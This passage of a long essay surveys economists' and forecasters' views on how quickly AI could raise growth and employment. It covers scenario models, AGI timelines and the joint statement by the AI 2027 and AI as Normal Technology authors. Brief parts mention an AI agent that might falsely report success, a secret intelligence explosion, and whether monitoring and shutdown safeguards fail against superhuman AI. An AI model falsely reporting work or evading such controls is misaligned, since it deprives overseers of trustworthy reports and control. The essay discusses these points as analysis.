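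Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to fall as AI gets cheaper, while value moves toward trust, human relationships and handmade things. Coyle gives the example of printing. In 1450, a monastery scribe needed about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing makes up only 0.5 percent of British GDP today, though the scribe might have expected it to become the main source of economic growth. Electricity generation makes up about 2 percent. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second, and people did not keep spending the same share of their income on light.

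Coyle is probably right about the share, but a small share does not show that a technology did little for growth. In the two-task example, AI's share of spending falls from 50 to 9 percent while output rises by 82 percent. Electricity is also a small part of GDP, but the economy could not exist without it. Coyle's argument is more persuasive about what happens after such a gain, when making the same thing even cheaper adds very little. It is weaker if AI keeps finding new ways to meet needs that people care about, and she agrees that AI's potential for discovery is immense.

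GDP could also miss some of what people gain. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, measured output may fall even though students learn just as much. Moll and Imas accept that such measurement problems exist, so weak GDP growth would not prove that AI had done little for people's lives.

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value. Jones's weak links are a reason to worry, because an attacker has to break only one. He argues that the same structure that slows AI's benefits may speed up its risks, for example if someone uses a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system or a virology lab. But cyberattacks would have to cause very large losses to keep growth low for many years. Cutting growth from 15 to 5 percent in one year would require damage worth about a tenth of output, and a single attack would not keep growth low afterwards.

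### Whether research needs to explode

Moll and Imas's last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively. Weak links such as clinical trials may slow this too. Aghion and his co-authors showed that bottlenecks in producing ideas can prevent explosive growth even when machines do much of the research.

A recent model gives reason to doubt that double-digit growth requires this assumption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI could affect the US economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15 percent a year even though AI has raised the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent. Nearly all of the growth comes from using AI in ordinary production. The model stops in 2030, so it leaves open whether this growth would last, but it shows that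 a burst of very fast growth is possible without an explosion in research.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The model treats capability and use as separate inputs. It includes the share of the economy's work tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much each use raises productivity. Other inputs are how much of this work AI does by itself, how many new tasks appear for people, and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. Tasks combine with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the example above. The table gives values for the start of 2030.

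| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| AI work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
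| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model would grow by 2 percent a year with 3.8 percent unemployment. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would rise above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, would earn 11.5 percent less than without AI, while wages in other occupations would be about a third higher.

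Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, stresses the role of use in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). In his model, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly labor's share of income (0.6) multiplied by AI's reach, its use and its gain per use, with the gain measured in logarithms. For the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. If the same AI were used only at the model's mid-2026 level of 10 percent, the result would be about 2.4 percent, less than the 3.2 percent from the much weaker AI of the substantial scenario.

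The two inputs overlap somewhat in the data. For 2026, Korinek and colleagues measure AI's reach partly by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude, Anthropic's model. A task that AI could do but nobody has tried it on therefore counts as out of reach. This makes the starting point conservative, and it means the measure of capability partly reflects slow diffusion.

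Moll and Imas argue that investment also matters. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If investors respond less readily to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 percent. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, the gain rises to 43 percent.

Moll and Imas note that even this model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. This only weakly supports their view, because Korinek and colleagues assign the scenarios no probabilities and say that current data cannot rule out any of them. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. The 15.4 percent figure also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. Spread over 20 years, an extra 32 percent of GDP would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

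Anthropic writes in *What will our economic future look like?*, its guide to the model for general readers, that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed an early draft saw that scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues agree that their estimate for research is probably too low, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030, and any fall in demand caused by job losses.

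### Competence and coordination

Imas has also proposed a reason why the economy has changed so little while AI agents have improved so much. In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), he, Andrew Koh and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg argue that economic change happens when organizations compete, and that an organization depends on people or machines working together. They conclude that a single agent is the wrong thing to study.

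They identify two capability thresholds, which Imas describes in a summary of the work: *competence*, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and *coordination*, which is the ability of agents to cooperate. AI could far surpass people at one without the other, and the three reserve the term artificial superintelligence for AI that has both. They expect coordination to bring much of the visible transformation, though most benchmarks do not yet measure coordination.

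The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms stop growing when organizing another activity internally costs more than buying it from someone else. Coordinating work inside a firm is costly because managers have limited attention and information gets lost between departments. AI agents that cooperate well enough could remove much of this cost, which would allow far larger firms and a very different economy.

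On this account, diffusion looks slow partly because AI still lacks some capabilities, as with the unreliable agents that Narayanan's team tested. A company may have a model that programs better than its best programmer and still need people to divide up the work, pass on information and settle conflicts. AI that coordinated better would reduce that need even if laws and habits stayed the same. But it would not produce a trial result sooner or make a court accept an AI's judgment.

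The three expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. A likely reason is that once AI can do a large part of someone's job, an employer can offer the next recruit lower pay without reorganizing the company. Replacing whole teams or building much larger firms also requires AI agents that can work together.

Whether wages change first depends on how flexible they are. Korinek and colleagues tested this in their extreme scenario. When wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. When wages adjust very slowly, they earn 2.8 percent more than they would without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed. Employers rarely cut existing employees' pay, while pay for new hires follows productivity closely. If Imas and his co-authors are right, starting salaries are probably the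 best place to look for an early effect.

### Delay or a lasting ceiling

Most of these arguments are about why rapid growth would be delayed. Firms can eventually build the data centers, agents can learn to coordinate, and AI can take over more of the research. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Jones also expects large gains once enough weak links are gone. Both positions are compatible with explosive growth later in the century.

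A lasting ceiling requires some essential work that AI never does, at any price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the case where no such work exists. He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which an economy can hold constant while it grows. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

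Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, likewise find that growth can become explosive even if automation slows toward the end. In their model, AI improves with the data that firms collect. When automation becomes complete in the long run, it always slows toward the end, with each halving of the work left to people taking longer than the one before. Growth still becomes explosive once they allow capital to accumulate.

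Relational goods are the hardest case for Restrepo's conclusion. He argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. An AI therapist that is always available and never tired might be worth more to a patient than a human one, and few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provides it. This argument is convincing where people mainly want the result, but less so where they want a particular person, or simply a human, because a better machine does not give them that. If people spend a growing share of their income on such things as they get richer, the limit on growth could be permanent, as Coyle's prediction about human relationships suggests. Land and other scarce physical inputs could also impose a lasting limit on growth, including by limiting computing power itself.

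Physical work would limit growth sooner. In Korinek and colleagues' data, cognitive occupations employ only 62.4 percent of American workers. If AI did all the work in those occupations and none in the others, the simple formula used above implies that output could rise to about 2.7 times its starting level with displaced workers idle, or about 7 times with all of them moved to the remaining jobs. Further growth would require robots or some other way to automate physical work.

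## Why others expect fast transformation once AI can replace workers

People who expect a fast transformation think that sufficiently capable AI would be like a new employee, who reads the files, asks colleagues how things work, makes some mistakes and improves, while the company hardly changes. Forecasts of slow impact rely heavily on the history of tools such as the electric motor, which manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to use well. If AI turns out to be more like the employee, the decades that electricity took are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

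The argument applies only to AI that can learn a job, so it doesn't establish when such AI will arrive. Some people who accept the argument expect that AI before 2030, and others around 2055.

### Slow adoption as a sign of missing capability

Patel (2025) made this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, two months before he interviewed Amodei, under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". His argument starts with what makes workers valuable. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

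Patel thinks this reply missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist's other tasks change from day to day. Building a training program for each of these tasks would cost more than it saved. The biologist's employer values her because she learns them from explanation and experience. Patel concludes that developers can't automate even one whole job by training a model on a fixed list of skills.

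Patel sees the AI companies' spending as evidence that their models cannot yet learn on the job. The companies buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If a model could soon pick up such skills at work, most of this spending would be wasted. Patel accepts that teaching a few common tools once, during training, makes sense, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

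To support his view that AI able to learn on the job would spread quickly, Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and argued that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that matched knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions, and he says AI companies' actual revenue falls four orders of magnitude short. The gap is enormous but closer to three orders of magnitude, since forecasters expected OpenAI alone to take in about $12 billion in 2025, compared with tens of trillions in wages.

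Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability, though. Competition between AI companies could push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces, so their revenue might stay modest even after their models had taken over a great deal of work. The comparison with immigrants is also weakest in the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays. A surgeon who trained abroad, however good, usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training before practicing in the United States. Immigrants fit in quickly where an employer can simply decide to hire them, which is the case in much of the economy but not in medicine or law.

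Another problem is that Patel infers what AI can do partly from how little companies pay for it. He writes that in 2020 he would have been certain that Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. It did not, and he concluded that jobs require more than he had realized. He may well be right, but if every disappointing year is taken as evidence of a missing capability, slow adoption can never be evidence of a diffusion lag. His view needs a test of capability that doesn't depend on revenue.

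Such a test would have to measure what Patel calls continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. He thought AI companies would make a start on it in 2026 but might need another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected AGI, which he defines as AI able to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, within "the next decade or two".

### AGI as extra labor

Patel does not calculate how fast an economy with such AI would grow. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, attempts this in a draft essay from April 2026. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then treats it as additional workers in a standard model of the economy:

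Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, so labor's share is two thirds. If L doubles and K stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Under Cunningham's assumptions, GDP would therefore rise by about 59 percent each year, although he writes that it would rise by a third.

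The doubling comes from computer chips. Cunningham assumes that there are 100 million human-equivalent AI workers at the start and that their number doubles every year. The starting number is roughly how many top-end AI chips (measured in units of Nvidia's H100) he expects in 2030. He writes that if all these AI workers worked in the United States, the effective labor force would roughly double each year. But growth would start more slowly, because the human part of the workforce doesn't double. Adding 100 million AI workers to the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs would raise output by about 38 percent, and the next two doublings of the AI workforce would add about 24 and 34 percent. Annual growth would approach 59 percent only once AI workers far outnumbered people.

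He also assumes that one chip can do the work of one person, and nobody knows whether that is right. But if each AI worker needed ten chips, the AI workforce would reach any given size only a little over three years later, because it doubles every year.

These figures leave out new investment. As output rises, people can build more machines, and Cunningham expects output to be doubling every year "pretty soon." How soon depends on investment. If the whole labor force doubles every year and investment stays at a fifth of output, close to the current American rate, growth rises from about 60 percent a year to nearly 80 percent after five years and about 97 percent after ten. This assumes that the capital stock starts at three times annual output and loses 5 percent of its value a year.

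Faster research would add to this. In a growth model by Charles Jones, productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. Cunningham supposes that research labor now grows by 5 percent a year. If it grew by 100 percent instead, productivity would grow 20 times as fast. He accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

### Whether bottlenecks can remain after AGI

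Moll, Imas and Jones would object that people still have to do some essential tasks, which hold back the rest. Cunningham answers that AGI has not arrived in that case, because AGI as he defines it can do those tasks too. He reads Jones and others as forecasting modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident.

His answer is correct for his definition, but AI that does most cognitive work falls well short of doing every task. His reply therefore only moves the bottlenecks to the period before AGI. Someone could accept everything he writes and still expect 20 years of highly capable AI and ordinary growth, followed by explosive growth when AI takes over the last few tasks. Capability would then arrive early in those 20 years and economy-wide impact at the end.

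Some bottlenecks also don't depend on which tasks AI can perform. Cunningham's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and capital, so extra workers remain fairly useful even without extra machines. Many economists' estimates are lower. With an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of labor would raise output by 50 percent, the next by 33 percent and the one after that by 20 percent, and output could not more than triple without more capital. AI workers with robot bodies could build that capital, so the shortage would delay growth rather than stop it, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly they could build factories and power plants. Another bottleneck is clinical trials, which would remain slow.

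Cunningham agrees that regulation would keep output below its potential. But he argues that as potential output kept doubling, the rules would have to become far more restrictive to hold actual output down, and companies or whole regions would have a growing incentive to evade them or break away. He similarly argues that if diffusion were slow, actual output would still grow very fast, even if it lagged far behind its potential.

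Another objection is that intelligence may be worth less than AI companies think, or that humans are already close to its limits. Cunningham's calculation avoids this problem because it requires only more workers, not smarter ones. He takes more seriously an argument he used to make at OpenAI, that companies can already hire people overseas to work online but spend little on it, so even free online labor might not change much. He now thinks they spend little because of the quality of the labor on offer, since many people who work entirely online earn a great deal.

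If customers prefer human teachers or therapists, Cunningham expects this to affect how much income goes to workers, while the output of everything else keeps doubling. He also notes that for 200 years people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with factory-made clothes and recorded music. His reply is less convincing as a forecast of GDP, because statisticians weight each good by how much people spend on it. If people came to spend nearly all their income on human services, doubling the output of everything else would add little to measured growth.

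### AI research first, the wider economy later

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes how AI might become this capable within a few years. Its main authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who previously founded an AI policy organization. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI.

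The effects on the rest of the economy are modest at first. In late 2026 AI takes some jobs and creates others, and junior programmers have trouble finding work. The Department of Defense buys more AI but is slow to integrate it because of bureaucracy and its procurement process. Narayanan and Kapoor might have predicted something similar up to this point.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release its best model, and only some of its staff and a few dozen government officials know everything the model can do. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of a successor that codes better than any human. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Yet OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the company also needs to run experiments and decide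 which ideas to pursue. AI 2027 predicts that AI will remove these weak links inside the company within months by learning to do the rest of the research.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026), Lifland said that in the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. He defined superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An "industrial explosion" follows in 2028, when AI systems start to build robots that build more robots. Most of the economic change therefore comes after AI has surpassed people at cognitive work. For part of 2027, someone looking only at public products and employment figures would miss the most important development.

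Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". They discussed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Even in that scenario, countries have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo presents the scenario as a proposal rather than a forecast, but he evidently thinks AI at the level of top human experts would make growth at about Cunningham's rate possible.

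As Alexander argued, OpenBrain's research does not have to wait for other organizations to adopt AI. But the industrial explosion depends on the outside world, because robots need factories, materials and permission to build. AI 2027 predicts that superintelligent AI and competition between countries will overcome those obstacles quickly. This prediction is much less certain than its argument about research inside AI companies, because it depends on physical construction and government decisions.

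### How the *AI 2027* authors' dates have moved

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think the authors were confident about 2027. They considered it the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives their medians for strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. The 2026 figures are for a very similar standard, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

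| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | not included |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | little changed | not included |

The April 2026 dates combine two posts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved both about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had again become slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's date of November 2028 comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. It is consistent with the median he gave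 Rodriguez for the full automation of AI research, which was the end of 2028.

The August dates are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the three forecasters now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, but they had not been clear about it.

In 2025 the medians moved later, partly because the forecasters corrected errors in their model. The medians moved earlier in 2026 because coding agents improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo had thought the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every five and a half months, and he revised this to four months. In both 2026 updates, the main milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

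By August the three had added a simpler way to estimate when that will happen. They estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate the gain. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers at a speedup of about 20. The gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

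The current speedup is very uncertain. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated a speedup of 4 times, while the evaluation organization METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 times and thought its result was too low. Even if the true figure were 1.2, Kokotajlo's method would delay the milestone by only about a year, to the spring of 2029. The date depends more on how fast the speedup grows. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, starting from a speedup of 2, the milestone would arrive in early 2030.

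Estimates of coding speed don't show how quickly hospitals, courts or factories would change, so the shift toward earlier dates in 2026 is almost entirely about capability. Even the capability forecasts cover a wide range. In the AXRP interview, which predates the April update, Lifland gave a median of two years for the step from automated coding to superintelligence, but also about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten.

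### Later arrival followed by rapid growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu agree with Cunningham about how AGI would affect growth, but they expect AGI much later than Kokotajlo does. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI, where they reviewed the arguments for explosive growth. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, they argued that AI able to replace remote workers was still decades away and that growth could become explosive once it existed. They and Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher, have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

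In a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett compared their estimates of when economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, or around 2060. Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040. They noted that Amodei's dates were about a third as far away as Barnett's, so proportionally Barnett disagreed with Amodei roughly as much as he did with Erdil.

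Both doubted that a "country of geniuses" doing scientific research would be the main source of growth. Society spends only a small part of its income on biologists and mathematicians. They expected more growth from AI that does ordinary work throughout the economy, such as extracting resources, organizing people and maintaining equipment. On this view, automating AI research first would matter much less than it does in *AI 2027*, unless it quickly led to AI that could do everything else.

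Erdil expected the ordinary work to be difficult for AI because it relies on skills that nearly all adults share, such as handling objects and adjusting a plan when something goes wrong. Evolution has had a long time to perfect these skills. He expected skills that evolution has not perfected, such as chess, to be easier for AI, and he cited the history of computer chess as evidence. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting better software as well as more powerful machines, to progress from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. A gap that large between two people suggests that there was never much selection pressure to improve the skill.

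His example of AI's weakness was Anthropic's model Claude playing a Pokémon game. Claude had been trained on countless guides and could have told a human player what to do, but it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. He saw some progress in this kind of practical competence, but far less than in mathematics. That evidence is now old, and coding agents have become much more useful since then, as the AI Futures Project's 2026 updates show. However, software work is easier to practice than most jobs because a program can often check whether the code works.

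In late 2023, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 40 years, and by 2025 he had shortened that to about 30. He found revenue the most informative evidence. He had predicted that leading AI companies would need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, but by 2025 he thought they would get there in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's revenue had been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's was still growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, so judged by revenue, Erdil's 2025 dates now look too late.

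Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil all treat AI companies' revenue as a measure of capability, but they draw different conclusions from it. Patel emphasizes that it is small compared with wages, while Kokotajlo emphasizes that it is growing fast. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year and that AGI would arrive well before revenue reached that level. He says even threefold annual growth would bring AI companies to AGI-level revenue by the early 2030s. These inferences are more reliable if companies start paying for a new capability soon after it appears. If adoption takes decades, today's revenue mostly reflects what AI could do some time ago, and capability may be more advanced than any of them infer.

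Erdil's dates are around 2055 for AI that can do any remote job and around 2060 for sustained growth above 5 percent. That lag of about five years is short for someone with such a late capability date. The lag he expects might be even shorter, because the gap between two medians can exaggerate the time between two events. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that his own medians for automated coding and for AI at the level of top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months, because a small chance of very long delays pushes the later date back.

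Barnett was less sure that AI capability would be enough to produce growth of 30 percent a year. His median estimate for reaching that rate was 20 years or slightly more, although he expected AI to be capable of producing it within 10 to 15 years or even sooner. He said that even if AI could do everything as well as humans at a low cost, he would be only 70 to 80 percent confident that growth would become that fast.

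## What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are probably the best-known short-timeline forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably the best-known diffusion skeptics. In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The participants looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a joint statement from his conversations with both sides. The five authors rewrote it several times, and Asterisk published it in November 2025.

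Of the statement's eleven points, two are mainly about what AI will be able to do, three are about its impact, and six are about safety and policy. Several depend on the definition of strong AGI given earlier, which the five describe informally as "humans in the cloud".

### Capability up to 2029

The five authors expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They think a single system could do this by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those benchmarks range from exam questions to SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes real software bugs.

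They also agree that the same system might still fail at ordinary errands. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose a flight that leaves too early, but would not book one to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost on the airline's website, book nothing and report success. They attribute these failures to the long tail of rare errors, which lets a system do well on average but far worse than any person in its worst cases. They still expect AI to be useful wherever someone can check its work. *AI 2027* expects that developers will probably fix these flaws within ten years, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects it to take much longer.

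Finally, all five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it anytime soon. The other three agreed "only barely", because Kokotajlo's median was 2030. His median has since moved to November 2028, so he would presumably no longer agree.

The wording makes some of these points easy to accept. One person might put the chance of saturated benchmarks by 2028 at 20 percent and another at 95 percent, and both could call it possible. Someone can expect AI to book flights perfectly by 2029 and still not be very surprised if it can't. The agreement would be more informative if the five had given probabilities.

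### Impact before and after strong AGI

All five authors think AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines now do far more physical work than people. They expect people to have plenty left to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

The five also agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, they expect that workers whose tasks are taken over by AI will probably be able to move to other tasks. Automating one part of AI research will speed up the research overall only moderately, because another part will become the bottleneck. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the software and workflows it needs.

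This is a concession from the *AI 2027* side. Only a few months earlier, Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project had disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with slow diffusion, and had argued that AI was already spreading in a profoundly abnormal way. Three people from the *AI 2027* side co-wrote the statement, but Alexander was not among them. The three add in a footnote that they think AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

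As a result, the five expect the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor usually trust forecasts of social change less than forecasts of technology. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. The five also said that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That prediction already looks doubtful after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, at least if mathematics counts as science.

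All five authors agree that if strong AGI is "developed and deployed" within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their *AI as Normal Technology* framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. If AI reached the same level more gradually, they think the framework might remain helpful along the way, but they consider the end of that path too distant to plan for.

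### Policy

Alignment is the problem of training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. The five agree that nobody has solved it, and they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not give current systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The five think the diffusion of AI is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks and other threats.

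Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted much of this agreement. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that compromise between the two worldviews was "unlikely to work", because a policy that helps in one future may do harm in the other. For example, restricting who can build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market in a few companies. Releasing models openly encourages competition and gives defenders better tools, but it could also make a dangerous system publicly available. They still hoped for consensus on measures that would help in either future, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government.

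The joint statement endorses these measures and does not mention licenses or open models. It can help a legislator write a bill both camps can support, but not resolve the choices that divide them. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the easy measures will be a huge challenge to implement.

### The remaining disputes

The five leave four large questions open.

| | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
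|---|---|---|
| Can a company build strong AGI in a laboratory? | Yes, and more likely than not within a decade | No, it would have to develop through feedback from real use |
| How far are benchmark scores from real usefulness? | The gap matters, but tests such as RE-Bench are important evidence about automating AI research | Very far: people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
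| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Capabilities improve rapidly | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
| Are safeguards other than alignment enough? | For weaker AI, but they will probably fail as AI becomes more and more superhuman | They will help to manage AI's impact, and alignment is helpful but not essential |

The 50-year prediction is the closest Narayanan and Kapoor come to a date for strong AGI. AI cannot do virtually everything at least as well as people while people still outperform the best AI in many jobs, so the prediction implies that strong AGI will not arrive before about 2075. The *AI 2027* authors' medians at the time ran from 2030 to 2035, which puts the two sides at least 40 years apart on when AI will be this capable. This is surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor are known for arguing that the speed of AI progress hardly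 matters to their forecast.

The argument about automated research is also about capability, and the AI Futures Project calls it the biggest disagreement. In his reply, Alexander expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. He expected progress to be continuous but very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about the limits on automated research. If so, they would expect some sudden effects, even if widespread diffusion took longer. Evidence that AI research was speeding up dramatically would therefore also bring the two sides closer on impact.

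The dispute over safeguards also depends partly on how capable each side expects AI to become. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as monitoring a system while it runs, giving it only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They argue that AI is much easier to control if it will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. *AI 2027* agrees that such methods work on weaker systems. If each side accepted the other's forecast of capability, it might well accept much of the other's view of safeguards.

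But some of the dispute is about what people will choose to do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to change in the world (power). They think people can keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so.

Newman separated these two parts before the joint statement appeared. In his 2025 essay *Lab vs. Life*, he reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's view to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in the loop and will not neglect other safety measures. Newman adds that the more capable AI becomes, the more tempting it will be to choose otherwise. He concludes, as he did from reading *AI 2027*, that we should watch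 whether capabilities race ahead or develop at a normal pace.

### How much of the agreement is a matter of definition

The shared claim about strong AGI may be true almost by definition, like theahura's conclusion about jobs. The five authors write that strong AGI would "by definition" match or exceed top humans at reliability, learning and adapting, so it would also be better at moving to new tasks.

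Under this definition, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments about work no longer applies. In their original essay, they argue that automated work becomes cheap and people move to tasks that AI cannot do yet, so the goalpost of AGI keeps moving away. If AI learns each new task at least as well as people do, people have no such tasks to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without changing their views on any AI system they expect to see.

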